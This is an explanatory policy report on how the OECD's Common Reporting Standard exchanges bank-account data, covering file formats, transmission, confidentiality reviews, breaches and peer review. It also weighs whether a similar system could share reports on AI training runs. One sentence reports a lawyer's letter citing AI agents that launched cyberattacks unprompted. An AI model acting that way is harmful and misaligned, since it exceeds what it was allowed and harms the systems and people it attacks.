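The message header comes first and gives the sending and receiving countries, the period and a unique reference number. Code CRS701 marks new data. The body identifies the bank and then contains one report per account. Code CRS502 means interest, and dividends would be CRS501. If Reis were resident in both Portugal and France, each country would receive a record. The guide recommends listing both residences in each record so that the two tax offices can see that they may have to settle her tax residence.

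Corrections depend on the reference numbers. Suppose the bank discovers that it actually paid EUR 1 650 in interest. Singapore sends a correction message (code CRS702) that repeats the whole account report with the new amount. The report is marked as corrected data (OECD2), has a new reference number, SG2025-AR2, and refers to the original report, SG2025-AR1. Singapore also repeats the bank's details, marked as unchanged (OECD0). A further correction would refer to SG2025-AR2, so Portugal can apply the corrections in the right order even if they arrive in the wrong one. The code OECD3 deletes a record.

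### Reporting errors in the file

Portugal's tax authority replies to each file with a status message, which has its own standard format. The OECD's *Common Reporting Standard Status Message XML Schema* (2019) separates errors in the file from errors in the records. A file error generally means that the receiving authority cannot open or use the file, perhaps because it could not decrypt it, found a virus or found that the file did not follow the schema. Portugal would normally reject such a file, and Singapore would have to send a new one.

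A record error is a fault in the data on one account, such as a balance above zero for an account marked as closed. The receiving authority would usually accept the file, list the faults and wait for corrections. It must tell the sender about file errors, but reporting record errors is only recommended, so the quality of the data depends partly on how much effort the receiving authority makes.

The guide illustrates the process with a series of messages between Canada and France. France cannot decrypt Canada's first file and rejects it. France can open the second file but rejects it for violating the schema. It accepts the third but points out ten minor record errors, and Canada then sends a file with only the ten corrected records. A sender must wait to send corrections until the receiver accepts the original file or 15 days have passed, so that corrections don't arrive before the file they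 correct.

Status messages can't carry questions about a taxpayer or a bank's conduct. Officials raise these through their usual contacts.

### Sending it through the Common Transmission System

Tax authorities send the files through the Common Transmission System, which began operating in September 2017 and which the Global Forum manages. The OECD's *Common Transmission System Request for Information* (2023), written for possible suppliers of a new version, describes how it works. Singapore signs the file with its private key to prove where it came from. It then compresses the file, encrypts it so that only Portugal's private key can open it, and attaches a small unencrypted label with the delivery information. Portugal reverses these steps and checks the signature.

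The system's operator can read the label but not the account data, and the system keeps the encrypted file only until Portugal collects it. There is no central database of the world's foreign bank accounts. Someone who hacked the system would find encrypted files in transit, and would have to hack a national tax authority to get readable ones.

Each authority can also specify which kinds of data it will exchange with each partner, and during which period. The system blocks a file if the two countries have no agreement to exchange that kind of data. In 2023, 110 jurisdictions used the system for around 150 000 transmissions a year. Files could be up to 250 megabytes, but most jurisdictions limited files to 100 megabytes.

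The shared system covers only the exchange between governments. Each tax authority still needs its own software to collect data from banks, sort them by country and load what it receives, which is a considerable task for a small administration. The OECD's *Global Forum Secretariat hosts event on developing a solution for automatic exchange* describes a workshop where 88 officials from 33 jurisdictions shared their experience of building such software.

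### Finding Marta Reis and checking her return

The Portuguese tax office now has a record with a name, a number and some amounts. Matching means finding the taxpayer it belongs to in the office's own register. With the tax number this is a simple lookup, and officials can confirm the result with her date of birth.

Without the number, they have to rely on her name, address and date of birth. Many Portuguese people have several surnames, and a bank may record only one of them. The format allows banks to enter an initial for a first name and tax authorities to transliterate names from another alphabet, which can produce more than one spelling. A record with a common name and an old address may match several people or none.

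After a match, the office can compare the interest with the foreign income on Reis's return for 2025, which she has already filed. The amounts can differ even for an honest taxpayer, because the sending country may decide what counts as interest under its own tax rules. Tax years also differ. The British tax year, for example, starts in April, so a calendar-year figure covers parts of two returns.

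If Reis has declared the interest, the office has no reason to pursue it. If she hasn't, it can write to her, ask her to correct the return or open an audit. At an assumed tax rate of 28%, she would owe EUR 448 on the interest. The EUR 80 000 balance may matter more to officials. Portugal doesn't tax the balance itself, but if her declared earnings could not have produced such savings, she may have failed to declare other income in earlier years.

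To pursue that question, the Portuguese office would need statements showing when the money arrived and from whom. It can ask Singapore for them through exchange on request, since it now has a named taxpayer, a bank and an account number. It can't order the Singaporean bank to explain a suspicious record, but under the model agreement in the OECD's 2014 text, it can notify Singapore that the bank may have made an error or broken the rules. Singapore must then take all appropriate measures available under its own law.

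### The agreements between Singapore and Portugal

Singapore's domestic law lets its tax authority collect the data from banks. Sending the data to Portugal also requires an international agreement, and the CRS uses two. One is the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a 1988 treaty amended in 2010, which permits its parties to exchange tax information automatically and restricts what the receiving country may do with it. The treaty leaves the details to the competent authorities, the national offices that handle exchanges.

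The competent authorities settled the details in the multilateral agreement (MCAA), which lists the data to be exchanged, sets the nine-month deadline and requires the common format. Because officials rather than parliaments decide these details, they can change a data field without amending the treaty.

Each jurisdiction that signs the MCAA also notifies a secretariat that it has the necessary laws and safeguards, and names the signatories with which it wants to exchange data. The agreement takes effect between Singapore and Portugal only once both have completed their notifications and named each other. The OECD's *Tax Transparency Resource Centre* therefore lists signatories separately from activated exchange relationships.

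The MCAA spares governments a great deal of negotiation because they sign one text and then activate it pair by pair. If 110 jurisdictions each made a separate agreement with every other, they would need 5 995 agreements. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) gives the number of partners to which each jurisdiction sent data in 2025, including those for which it searched and found no accounts. Singapore had 86 and Portugal had 90. The total for all jurisdictions is about 8 700 one-way links, or more than 4 000 two-way relationships if every link ran in both directions.

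The MCAA lets a government choose which partners to list, but jurisdictions that commit to the CRS through the Global Forum promise to exchange with every jurisdiction that wants their data and meets the confidentiality standard. A government that refused a qualifying partner for political reasons would break that commitment.

Activation by pairs also limits the damage when something goes wrong, because one pair can stop exchanging data while the others continue. Under the model agreement, an authority can immediately suspend exchange with another if it finds significant non-compliance, such as a breach of confidentiality, a failure to send adequate data, or exemptions for banks or accounts that defeat the purpose of the CRS. Either side can also end the exchange for any reason with 12 months' notice, but must keep the data it has already received confidential.

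### Jurisdictions that send without receiving

The exchange between Singapore and Portugal is reciprocal, so Portugal also reports on accounts that residents of Singapore hold in Portuguese banks. Some jurisdictions send data but do not receive it. The Cayman Islands sent data to 84 partners in 2025 but has no income tax, so its government has little use for information on residents' foreign accounts. The full 2014 edition of the standard includes a non-reciprocal model agreement for such cases, and the MCAA allows a signatory to choose the same arrangement.

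Other jurisdictions want the data but have not yet passed the Global Forum's confidentiality assessment. They can send data, but not receive it, while they improve their safeguards. Non-reciprocal participation probably explains much of why roughly 110 jurisdictions sent data in 2025 but none had more than 90 partners.

A government that sends data without receiving any bears the costs of the system and gets none of the tax revenue. Its partners still need its data, because savers could otherwise move their money to its banks. A financial centre with no income tax may therefore be one of the most useful participants, even though it has the least to gain.

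### Which steps depend on tax

Governments could use the file format, the correction procedure and the transmission system for other subjects with little change. The correction codes work for any record with a unique reference number, and the transmission system cannot read the contents of the files it carries. According to the OECD's *Generic Status Message XML Schema* (2020), the system also handles requests about individual taxpayers, spontaneous exchanges and several other kinds of tax cooperation. By 2023 it could carry 25 types of data. All of them concerned tax because governments built the system for that purpose and the convention authorises exchange only for tax purposes, not because of a technical limit. Activation by pairs needs a common text, a body to receive notifications and a treaty that permits the exchange, so governments could also use it to share reports on training runs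 under a treaty of their own.

The steps at either end are harder to separate from tax. Reis's tax residence determines which government receives the report. Anti-money-laundering checks help the bank establish who she is, but not which country to report her to. Her tax number identifies her because Portugal already uses it for its own taxpayers. The balance and interest are useful because officials can compare them with her declared income.

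## Confidentiality assessments and what happens when data leak

Portugal's tax office has to decrypt the file from Singapore before it can use Marta Reis's account record. After that, the record's security depends on the office's own computers and staff. The CRS therefore sets conditions for receiving data. The Global Forum, a body of 172 jurisdictions that oversees the tax transparency standards, assesses whether each authority meets them.

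### Core Requirement 3

The Global Forum calls these conditions Core Requirement 3. Jurisdictions must keep exchanged information confidential, protect it properly and use it only as the exchange agreement allows. The OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment* divide the requirement into three parts with nine sub-requirements.

| Part | Sub-requirement | What a jurisdiction needs |
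|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Legal framework | 3.1.1 Confidentiality law | Laws that protect taxpayer data and allow access, disclosure and use only in limited circumstances that fit the treaty |
| 3.2 Information security | 3.2.1 Overall management | A written security policy that senior managers own, and regular assessment of risks |
| | 3.2.2 Staff | Background checks, regular training, and procedures for people who leave or change jobs |
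| | 3.2.3 Premises | Secure perimeters and control over who enters |
| | 3.2.4 IT systems | Protection for devices, networks and software, with access only for staff who need it |
| | 3.2.5 Handling of information | Rules for classifying, sharing, storing and destroying data |
| | 3.2.6 Operations | Logs and alerts that reveal unauthorised access, plus audits and incident management |
| 3.3 Enforcement | 3.3.1 Penalties | Significant penalties for improper access, disclosure or use |
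| | 3.3.2 Response to breaches | Procedures to investigate a breach, correct its causes and notify other authorities |

An authority's information security must follow the ISO/IEC 27000 series of international standards or an equivalent framework. These standards mainly cover how an organisation manages security, which includes identifying its risks, choosing controls to reduce them, making particular people responsible and checking the results. The CRS adds a minimum set of controls, and the OECD expects each authority to have others that suit its own systems and risks. Two tax offices can therefore both pass the assessment with quite different controls.

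The requirement also applies to bodies that process exchanged data in places with no taxes to administer. An AI regulator could probably undergo the same kind of assessment, since little in the nine sub-requirements is specific to tax apart from the references to taxpayers and treaties.

### Assessment before and after the first exchange

The Global Forum assesses a jurisdiction's data security before it receives any data and again once exchanges are under way. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) explains that the earlier assessment checks whether security arrangements meet international standards. The later one covers the systems that now hold foreign data and whether the authority adapts them to new threats. Independent experts carry out the assessments, according to *Protection on human rights grounds*, guidance from the British tax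 authority, HMRC. They consider both the written policies and how well the safeguards work in practice.

A confidentiality assessment can take years. The State Tax Service of Ukraine says its assessment began in 2019 and the final stage took place over four days in December 2023. It received the approved report on 26 June 2024 and says the multilateral agreement (MCAA) took effect for Ukraine on 28 June. The pandemic and the war probably caused some of the delay. Developing countries can ask for a preliminary assessment, which the OECD uses to help them draw up a realistic plan before the actual assessment.

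Jurisdictions that pass a confidentiality assessment can be assessed again. The Bulgarian Ministry of Finance has welcomed a Global Forum decision to hold a further round of assessments with a new monitoring mechanism. Governments may also make their own checks. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance, a 2017 Swiss decree required the government to examine whether new partner states met the conditions before Switzerland first sent them account data.

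If the assessors find a substantive problem, the jurisdiction must fix it before it can receive data or continue receiving them. Until then, it may have to send data without receiving any. This gives governments a good reason to improve their security, but it is hardest on poor countries, which have the least money for security and may badly need the tax revenue.

A failure can also affect other kinds of exchange, because the bodies overseeing some other tax standards may rely on the same assessments.

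### Limits on use and the right to suspend

A tax office may use the data only for tax administration, but HMRC says some treaties allow other uses, such as investigating terrorist financing, if the sending jurisdiction agrees beforehand. A Portuguese prosecutor who wanted Reis's record for a case unrelated to tax would therefore need Singapore's consent. HMRC won't approve a use that conflicts with British public policy.

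The model agreement lets an authority suspend exchange with a partner in serious breach. Since 2021, an amendment in the Swiss parliament's *Internationaler automatischer Informationsaustausch in Steuersachen* (2020) has required Switzerland to suspend automatic exchange with a partner for as long as that partner fails the OECD's confidentiality and security requirements.

### Bulgaria, 2019

In July 2019 someone sent the media data stolen from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. Tax Notes, a tax news service, reported that the hackers had accessed 3% of the agency's databases and that the leak covered about 4 million living and 1.1 million dead Bulgarians. The files contained names, addresses, identification numbers, tax returns and social security information.

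Bulgaria confirmed to the OECD that the stolen records included exchanged data. Donal Godfrey, acting head of the Global Forum's secretariat, called it the first breach of CRS data. Canada said that a small number of people were affected, and Belgium confirmed that the hackers had taken data on its residents. In both cases the stolen records concerned accounts in Bulgaria as well as accounts abroad, so the hackers had taken both data that Bulgaria had received from its partners and data that it had collected for them.

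The thieves got the records from a national tax office, where they were readable, so the shared transmission system was not at fault. The office must already have satisfied the Global Forum's assessors, since it could not otherwise have received any data. Bulgaria's data protection commission later concluded that the office had not taken enough measures to protect personal data, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures*. The commission fined the office BGN 5.1 million, or about EUR 2.6 million.

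The Global Forum suspended every jurisdiction's obligation to send data to Bulgaria and sent a team of security experts there. Belgium immediately stopped all automatic exchange with Bulgaria, and Germany suspended its exchange of income tax and VAT data. The Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance announced that Switzerland would hold back the 2018 account data. Singapore also stopped, according to *Accountability for Bulgaria’s Personal Data Leak*, an article from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights.

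Bulgaria still had to send data, and the OECD's yearly figures show that it did so to 65 partners in 2019, 71 in 2020 and 73 in 2021. The breach also affected a separate exchange of reports in which large multinational groups state their income and taxes country by country. Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020) describes a December 2019 letter in which the agency told taxpayers that Bulgaria would send these reports but temporarily receive none.

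The OECD said exchanges would resume only after a satisfactory review and gave no date. A search found no announcement of when partners began sending account data to Bulgaria again, and the OECD's figures don't show this because they count only the partners to which a jurisdiction sends data. The December letter suggests that the Global Forum had not fully cleared Bulgaria by the end of 2019.

Suspending exchange with Bulgaria protected records that partners had not yet sent, but it did not help people whose data were already public. The Digital Freedom Fund complains that the Bulgarian tax agency never properly told these people what had leaked, and offered only a basic website where they could check whether they were affected. Bulgarian banks also went on reporting their foreign customers to the hacked agency, so those customers' data remained at risk.

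### Curaçao, 2025

Curaçao, a Caribbean island with its own tax administration, sent data to 78 partners in 2024 and to none in 2025. According to the OECD's *Exchanges of information under the AEOI Standard* (2026), which gives the position on 23 January, Curaçao has temporarily suspended exchanges while it reviews its confidentiality and data safeguards.

Criminals attacked Curaçao's tax office with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The office closed on 24 July 2025 and resumed full service on 4 August, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Tax Office Resumes Full Services After Cyberattack* (2025). Dutch experts helped with the recovery, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It is unclear whether the attackers copied any personal or financial data, and a Dutch cybersecurity report does not establish whether they did, according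 to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Ransomware Attack on Curaçao Tax Office Highlights Growing Cyber Risks* (2025).

The attack came about two months before the September deadline for sending data, so it probably led to the suspension, but the OECD has not said so. In October 2025 the lawyer Filippo Noseda, a persistent critic of the CRS, wrote to the OECD about a similar case. *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission* (Noseda, 2025) reported that one participating jurisdiction had stopped transfers to an unnamed partner while the Global Forum investigated "a possible security incident".

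Domestic reporting has continued in Curaçao, where the Ministry of Finance's *Notice to Financial Institutions* (2026) reminded banks in March 2026 to file their 2025 data by the end of the month. Curaçao can therefore send the missing records once the review is over, and its partners may receive the data late rather than lose it. Bulgaria's partners continued to receive data after the breach there, but Curaçao's did not. A government that relied on one country's reports would have no other source for them during such a gap.

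### Russia since 2022

The OECD's tables show Russia sending data to 69 partners in 2021 and "No data" for every year since, without explanation. Russia's entry covers only the data it sent, so evidence of which countries stopped sending data to Russia comes from the governments themselves.

Britain announced on 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it was suspending all exchange of tax information with Russia. The UK government's *UK suspends tax co-operation with Russia* (2022) describes the aim as economic pressure. Britain did not want to help Russia collect more tax by sending it account data. Guernsey, a British dependency with a large financial industry, gave the same reason (States of Guernsey, 2022). The announcement may have changed little for bank accounts, since the Association of European Businesses' *UK halts cooperation with Russia on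 tax information exchanges* (2022) says that Britain had already stopped CRS exchange with Russia in 2019.

Switzerland followed in September 2022, suspending exchange with Russia under a clause in the tax convention that lets a party withhold information when disclosure would be contrary to its public policy. The Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends exchange of tax-related information with Russia* (2022) says that all EU member states, the United States, Canada and Britain had reacted in the same way. Neither the British nor the Swiss announcement mentions any weakness in Russia's data security.

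Russia's own list of exchange partners gives a different impression. GGI, a network of law and accounting firms, reports that the Russian tax service removed Switzerland in December 2022 because the Swiss had sent a formal notice, but still listed Germany and Austria. The December 2025 version names 71 states and nine territories, according to RegFollower, a regulatory news site. That list is poor evidence that data arrive, because its new entries include Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, which the OECD doesn't expect to begin exchanging with anyone until 2027.

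Britain and Guernsey objected to Russia's lawful use of the data. Neither accused Russia of leaking records or using them for anything other than tax collection, and a perfect confidentiality assessment would not have changed their decision. Governments that exchanged reports on AI training would face this problem more often, since some of them already treat each other's AI industries as a military concern.

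### What a leaked training-run file would reveal

A leaked CRS record typically exposes one person's identifying details and the balance of one account. Criminals can use these details for fraud, and the consequences could be grave for a few people, such as dissidents with savings abroad. Most records are of little interest individually. John Harrington, a lawyer at Dentons, told Tax Notes that tax agencies gather a great deal of "hay" that they don't know how to use, although hackers do.

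If the threshold for reporting training runs were 10^26 FLOP, a year's reports might concern only a handful of companies, and each record could be worth stealing. Suppose one record shows a developer renting 60 000 H100 chips for 90 days from 1 January. That is about 130 million chip-hours, which would cost around USD 260 million at an assumed price of USD 2 per chip-hour. A competitor would learn roughly how much the developer was spending and could guess that a new model was due within months. If the record also identified the data centre, a spy would know where to look for the unfinished model.

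These facts lose value quickly once the developer releases the model. A regulator wants to hear of a training run while it can still act, which is also when the information is most useful to a thief. The tax system largely avoids this difficulty. Portugal loses little by receiving a record late, because it can still collect tax on interest that is 20 months old.

Military work is more sensitive still. If a defence ministry or its contractor rented computing from a commercial provider, a record of the customer and the dates could reveal a secret programme, even without technical details. Governments would presumably insist on exempting military runs. But other countries could not check whether a run was military, and a government could use the exemption to hide a commercial developer's work.

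### Why removing names would not help much

Data handlers often protect people by removing names and leaving only details that many people share. A file might list hundreds of Portuguese residents with savings of about EUR 80 000 in Singapore, so those details alone would not identify Reis.

Very few companies can pay for the largest training runs, and the public knows who they are. A record without a name would still give a country, a period and an amount of computing. If only one developer had access to a large enough data centre in that country, anyone could identify the developer. In other cases, a reader could match the run to a big model released a few months after it ended.

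Codes would have a similar weakness. Governments might calculate a code from each company's registration number with a public formula, so that reports on the same developer from two countries would match. A thief could put the registration numbers of the 20 most likely companies through the formula and compare the results with the stolen codes. Adding a secret key to the formula would prevent this, but every authority that produced codes would need the key, and a thief could steal it from any of them.

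Reports without names would also be much less useful. A government needs to know which of its companies trained the model before it can check whether that company complied with the law, just as Portugal needs to know that the account belongs to Reis.

### Tax-office security against an intelligence service

The controls in Core Requirement 3 are sensible protection against criminals and careless or dishonest staff, but an intelligence service can spend years on one target, recruit an employee, or exploit a software flaw unknown to its manufacturer. Bulgarian authorities charged two employees of a local cybersecurity company over the 2019 theft. If they were responsible, a tax office that had met the standard lost millions of records to an opponent far weaker than an intelligence service.

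Under the OECD's principle that controls should fit the risks, an authority holding compute records would have to prepare for attacks by foreign states. Few governments could afford such defences outside their military and intelligence agencies. Assessors would also struggle to judge them, since governments don't show foreign officials how they protect their secrets.

Partners can respond to a breach only if someone notices it. Bulgaria's partners could suspend exchange because the stolen files went to the media. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep a breach secret, and partners would go on sending new records that it could read.

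The risk also grows with the number of copies. Under the CRS, a record normally goes to only one country. Suppose instead that 20 authorities each received every training-run report, and that each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18% a year.

Limits on how shared data may be used work for tax because an official who opens a taxpayer's record generally wants it for the permitted purpose. With AI training reports, some receiving governments might themselves misuse the data. They could pass a rival's reports to their intelligence services or to a favoured company without leaving any sign that the sender could see. Assessors can read a country's confidentiality law, but they have little hope of detecting a secret decision to ignore it.

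In August 2026 Noseda asked for a temporary halt to CRS exchange and an independent security audit, citing attacks on government databases and reports of cyberattacks that AI agents had launched unprompted. His letter, *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data (CRS/BO)* (2026), comes from Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that has opposed the CRS for years. He has also asked the OECD whether it has sought assurances that governments have not built back doors into the transmission system, though the letter contains no evidence that they have. A general halt seems out of proportion to one confirmed leak of CRS data, but an audit would be a reasonable condition for any government that proposed to send compute records through the same system.

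### Reporting less

The best reply to these objections is to exchange much less information. A report could give the developer's name, the calendar quarter and a broad band for the computing used, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. It would leave out the data centre, the type and number of chips, the exact dates and everything about the model's design. A thief would learn that a well-known AI company had trained a very large model that quarter. Competitors and journalists often suspect this already, and the company usually confirms it by releasing the model.

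Reporting the number of operations in a training run only as a tenfold band would make the developer's costs much harder to estimate. At a fixed price per operation, a USD 260 million run could fall in the same band as one costing over USD 2 billion. Sending each report only to governments with a particular claim to it, instead of to every participant, would also reduce the number of offices that a spy could attack.

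Reporting compute in bands makes it harder to detect a developer that splits a training run between providers. Two providers in different countries might each report 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the same customer. The total could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the receiving government couldn't tell whether the customer had passed 10^26 without asking both countries for exact figures. Tax authorities already supplement yearly files with such requests. A country would send detailed training records only when another government had a specific reason to ask, and it could demand stricter protection for them than for the yearly file.

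Secret military runs would remain a gap. Governments share classified material mostly with allies, under security agreements much stricter than Core Requirement 3. An exchange on those terms might keep its records safe, but it would probably have few members, and rival countries would be the least likely to join together.

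## Peer review by other tax administrations

Portugal's tax office cannot inspect a bank in Singapore. If the bank leaves out Marta Reis's account, Portuguese officials have no way of noticing. They depend on Singapore to supervise its own banks, although the tax is owed to Portugal. Governments that apply the CRS therefore take part in peer reviews organised by the Global Forum, in which officials from other tax administrations judge a jurisdiction's laws and how well it enforces them.

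### How a review works

The reviewers work from terms of reference that divide a jurisdiction's duties into three core requirements. Core Requirement 1 covers collecting data from banks and other institutions, and Core Requirement 2 covers sending the data abroad. Reviewers examine both requirements, first in law and then in practice. The Global Forum assesses Core Requirement 3, on confidentiality, separately and does not publish the results, so nobody can judge data security from the published ratings. Bulgaria, for example, has the top rating for practice despite the 2019 data theft.

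The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2024 Update* (2024) describes the legal review. Global Forum secretariat staff read a jurisdiction's laws and draft recommendations where they find gaps. All the governments applying the CRS can comment. The AEOI Peer Review Group, a committee that now has 30 members, approves the findings, and then all the governments adopt them.

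For Core Requirement 1, the staff compare the jurisdiction's rules on identifying customers and reporting accounts with those in the CRS. They check whether tax evaders could use any kind of institution or account that the jurisdiction has exempted. They also check that the authorities can punish violations and stop schemes designed to avoid reporting. For Core Requirement 2, they read the exchange agreements and check that the jurisdiction exchanges data with every partner that wants the data and can protect it. A government that suspects a partner of stalling over an agreement can ask for a peer review of the delay.

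Reviewers then rate the legal framework "In Place", "In Place But Needs Improvement" or "Not In Place". The middle category includes both countries with one material gap and countries with several.

In the initial review of practice, assessors from other governments worked from their desks. Each jurisdiction supplied statistics and described how it supervised its institutions. Its exchange partners said whether its files had arrived on time and were usable, and how quickly it had dealt with problems. The assessors followed up on anything unclear and wrote a short report.

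To earn "On Track", the best rating in this desk review, a jurisdiction only needed to have a complete plan for supervising its institutions, to have started carrying it out, and to exchange data successfully, with no evidence found by the assessors that the plan would fail. "Partially Compliant" generally meant that a jurisdiction had a plan but had not fully put it into effect, and "Non-Compliant" that it had no complete plan. The assessors relied heavily on each government's account of itself, and the OECD warns that the statistics are not always comparable.

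A second round of reviews began in 2023 to test practice more thoroughly in the 99 jurisdictions that committed to start exchanging in 2017 or 2018. Two assessors from other jurisdictions and a member of the secretariat spend several days in each one. They meet policy officials, legal advisers, compliance auditors and financial regulators, as well as representatives of banks, insurers, trustees and fund managers. By November 2025 the Global Forum had a pool of 81 assessors from 45 jurisdictions, who had made 91 visits.

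After the visit, the assessors present their findings to the Peer Review Group and the jurisdiction responds. The group then approves an internal interim report with a provisional rating, which gives the jurisdiction time to correct its faults before the assessors update the report for publication. The jurisdiction's partners also comment every year on the data they receive. The final ratings will combine law and practice on a four-step scale from "Compliant" to "Non-Compliant".

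The OECD planned to publish these reports in 2026. According to the Greek news sites Reporter.gr and Dnews, the Peer Review Group had 20 draft reports on the agenda for its meeting in Athens from 12 to 15 October 2026. A search in early December found no published results from the second round, so the ratings below come from the OECD's 2025 update.

### Good laws and weak supervision

The Global Forum has assessed the laws of 118 jurisdictions. It found 73 legal frameworks in place, 41 needing improvement and four not in place. Jordan and Montenegro had no domestic law on the subject. The reviewers have made 966 recommendations, and governments have dealt with 735 of them, or 76%. So far, 88 jurisdictions have changed their laws in response.

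That is a high rate for recommendations that no court can enforce. Governments care about the published ratings, partly because other bodies use the Global Forum's findings. Panama, for example, spent more than six years on the EU's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions after the Global Forum found that it fell short on exchanging information on request (A&O Shearman, *EU Tax Blacklist (October 2026)*, 2026).

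The largest group of outstanding recommendations concerns exemptions for institutions and accounts that don't qualify for them under the CRS. Some countries also have no power to punish a customer for a false self-certification. If Reis had opened her account in such a country and lied about where she lived, the local authority could not have punished her for the lie, even after discovering it.

The results for practice are weaker than those for law. Among 108 jurisdictions, assessors rated 68 as on track, 19 as partially compliant and 21 as non-compliant. The OECD lists each jurisdiction's ratings for law and for practice, so readers can count how often the two agree.

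| Legal framework | On Track in practice | Partially Compliant | Non-Compliant | No rating for practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Place | 51 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 73 |
| In Place But Needs Improvement | 17 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 41 |
| Not In Place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 68 | 19 | 21 | 10 | 118 |

Jurisdictions with better laws tend to do better in practice. Of the jurisdictions with complete laws and a rating for practice, 71% were on track, compared with 49% of those whose laws needed improvement. But ten of the non-compliant jurisdictions, almost half, had complete laws. They include the Bahamas, Belize, Kuwait, Seychelles and Curaçao.

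The contrast looks somewhat sharper than it was because most ratings for practice date from 2022, while the legal ratings run to 2025. Six of the 21 non-compliant jurisdictions have since fixed the legal gaps behind their poor rating. Even if all six are among the ten with complete laws, at least four of those ten were rated non-compliant for some other reason.

Usually, these jurisdictions had done little to find out whether their institutions' reports were complete and accurate. Many had only checked that the banks on a list of licensed institutions had filed a report. Eight of the 21 were nevertheless on track for the exchange itself. Their partners received files on time and in the right format from governments that had no proper system for checking the contents.

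Many of the non-compliant jurisdictions are small islands whose tax administrations have few staff and, in some cases, a large financial sector to supervise. A country that attracts foreign-owned data centres could similarly have a good reporting law but nobody able to check what the companies file.

### What tax authorities found at the institutions

The peer reviewers judge how a government supervises its financial institutions. The national tax authority does the supervising and first has to identify which institutions should be reporting. Licensed banks and insurers appear on regulators' lists. Investment companies that no regulator supervises are harder to find, so one jurisdiction added questions about the CRS to companies' annual filings with its registrar. Other jurisdictions obtain full client lists from trustees and fund administrators and check whether a selection of those clients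 should be reporting.

According to the OECD, 80% of jurisdictions have some form of registration for reporting institutions, and 64% require institutions with no reportable accounts to report that every year. About 79% check the quality of the data before sending it abroad.

More thorough checks mean visiting the institution. In one jurisdiction, auditors begin by interviewing the staff responsible for the CRS and reading their procedures. They then obtain a list of all the institution's accounts and inspect the documents for a sample of them. Finally, they give the institution a list of faults to correct. These auditors found reportable accounts that the institutions had not reported, as well as missing tax numbers and self-certifications. More often, the institution had a self-certification but had never checked whether it was reasonable.

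Since 2022, tax authorities have sent more than 100 000 questionnaires and reviewed the procedures of more than 35 000 institutions. They have also carried out over 2 400 comprehensive reviews covering more than 20 000 institutions, since a single review can cover many trusts with the same trustee. They found about 700 institutions that had substantially failed to comply. They also found about 1.9 million accounts that institutions had misreported or not reported in 2022, and 1.8 million in 2023.

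This is a little over 1% of the accounts that institutions report in a year. It isn't an error rate, because authorities look where they expect trouble. They also cannot check every file, so nobody knows how many errors remain. Many of the corrections came before the data went abroad, so partners received better data than the banks first supplied.

The number of accounts that banks reported as undocumented fell from 1 033 899 in 2020 to 310 690 in the latest year for which each jurisdiction had figures. Much of the drop came from correcting many institutions that had mistakenly used the label for every account without a self-certification. The correction still matters to a country like Portugal, which receives no record of an undocumented account.

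At first, tax authorities mostly asked institutions to correct their mistakes. They have since become more willing to punish them. In the second round of reviews, jurisdictions have reported more than 4 400 penalties for late, missing or inaccurate reports and for careless checks on customers, an average of about 50 for each jurisdiction the assessors had visited.

The Cayman Islands' new rules go further than most. According to *Important Changes To Cayman Islands CRS Framework*, a guide by the law firm Maples Group, the Cayman authority can now penalise an institution for a missed filing without prior notice. Institutions must also declare that their information is "adequate, accurate and current" and have a contact person in the islands by 31 January 2027. Mondaq's *Cayman CRS PPoC* gives an indicative penalty of CI$10 000, about USD 12 000, for failing to provide required information.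 A large investment fund could easily pay that, so the threat of an inspection is probably a stronger deterrent.

All these figures come from the governments under review, which have a reason to show that they have been busy. The figures also measure activity more often than accuracy. The strongest sign that the supervision works is that jurisdictions credited their checks with finding around 500 000 accounts in 2022 alone that would otherwise have gone unreported. The number of institutions filing reports has also grown by a third since 2021, though some of that growth must have other causes.

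### Inspecting compute providers

A tax authority with thousands of reporting institutions can visit only some of them, but very few companies own enough AI chips for the largest training runs, so a national regulator could inspect each of its compute providers every year. Foreign reviewers could also do more than they do under the CRS. They could watch an inspection or repeat part of it, which would make them less dependent on the regulator's account of its own work.

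The most useful check would compare the hours a provider has billed with the chips it has installed. Suppose a data centre contains 100 000 H100 chips. In a 90-day quarter they can supply 100 000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. The provider's records might show 150 million hours billed to customers, 30 million used by its own staff and 36 million when chips were idle or under repair. These add up to 216 million, as they should.

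To conceal a training run of about 10^26 FLOP, which would keep 60 000 of the chips busy for the whole quarter, the provider would have to describe 130 million chip-hours, or 60% of the capacity, as something else. It could claim that the chips were idle, but an H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 60 000 of them working hard would use up to 42 megawatts before cooling, and the electricity supplier's meter would show this. If the provider instead spread the hours among invented customers, their payments should appear in its bank statements. At USD 2 per chip-hour, USD 260 million would be missing.

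The check is much weaker for smaller runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need about 6 000 of these chips for the quarter, or 13 million chip-hours. That is only 6% of the data centre's capacity, and a provider could easily hide it in the centre's 36 million idle chip-hours. Reviewers could look for the run in detailed records of each machine, but the provider produces those records.

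| What the provider reports | What a reviewer could compare it with | What the reviewer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips installed | The chip maker's sales records, and tests on a random sample of machines | Chips at a site that the provider has not declared |
| Hours billed to customers | Invoices, payments received and machine logs | Work paid for in some other way, such as with shares |
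| Hours used by the provider itself | Logs of the software that assigns jobs to machines | Altered logs, since there are no invoices |
| Idle time | Electricity meters | Small runs |
| Customer's identity | Company registers and ownership documents | Front companies with convincing papers |
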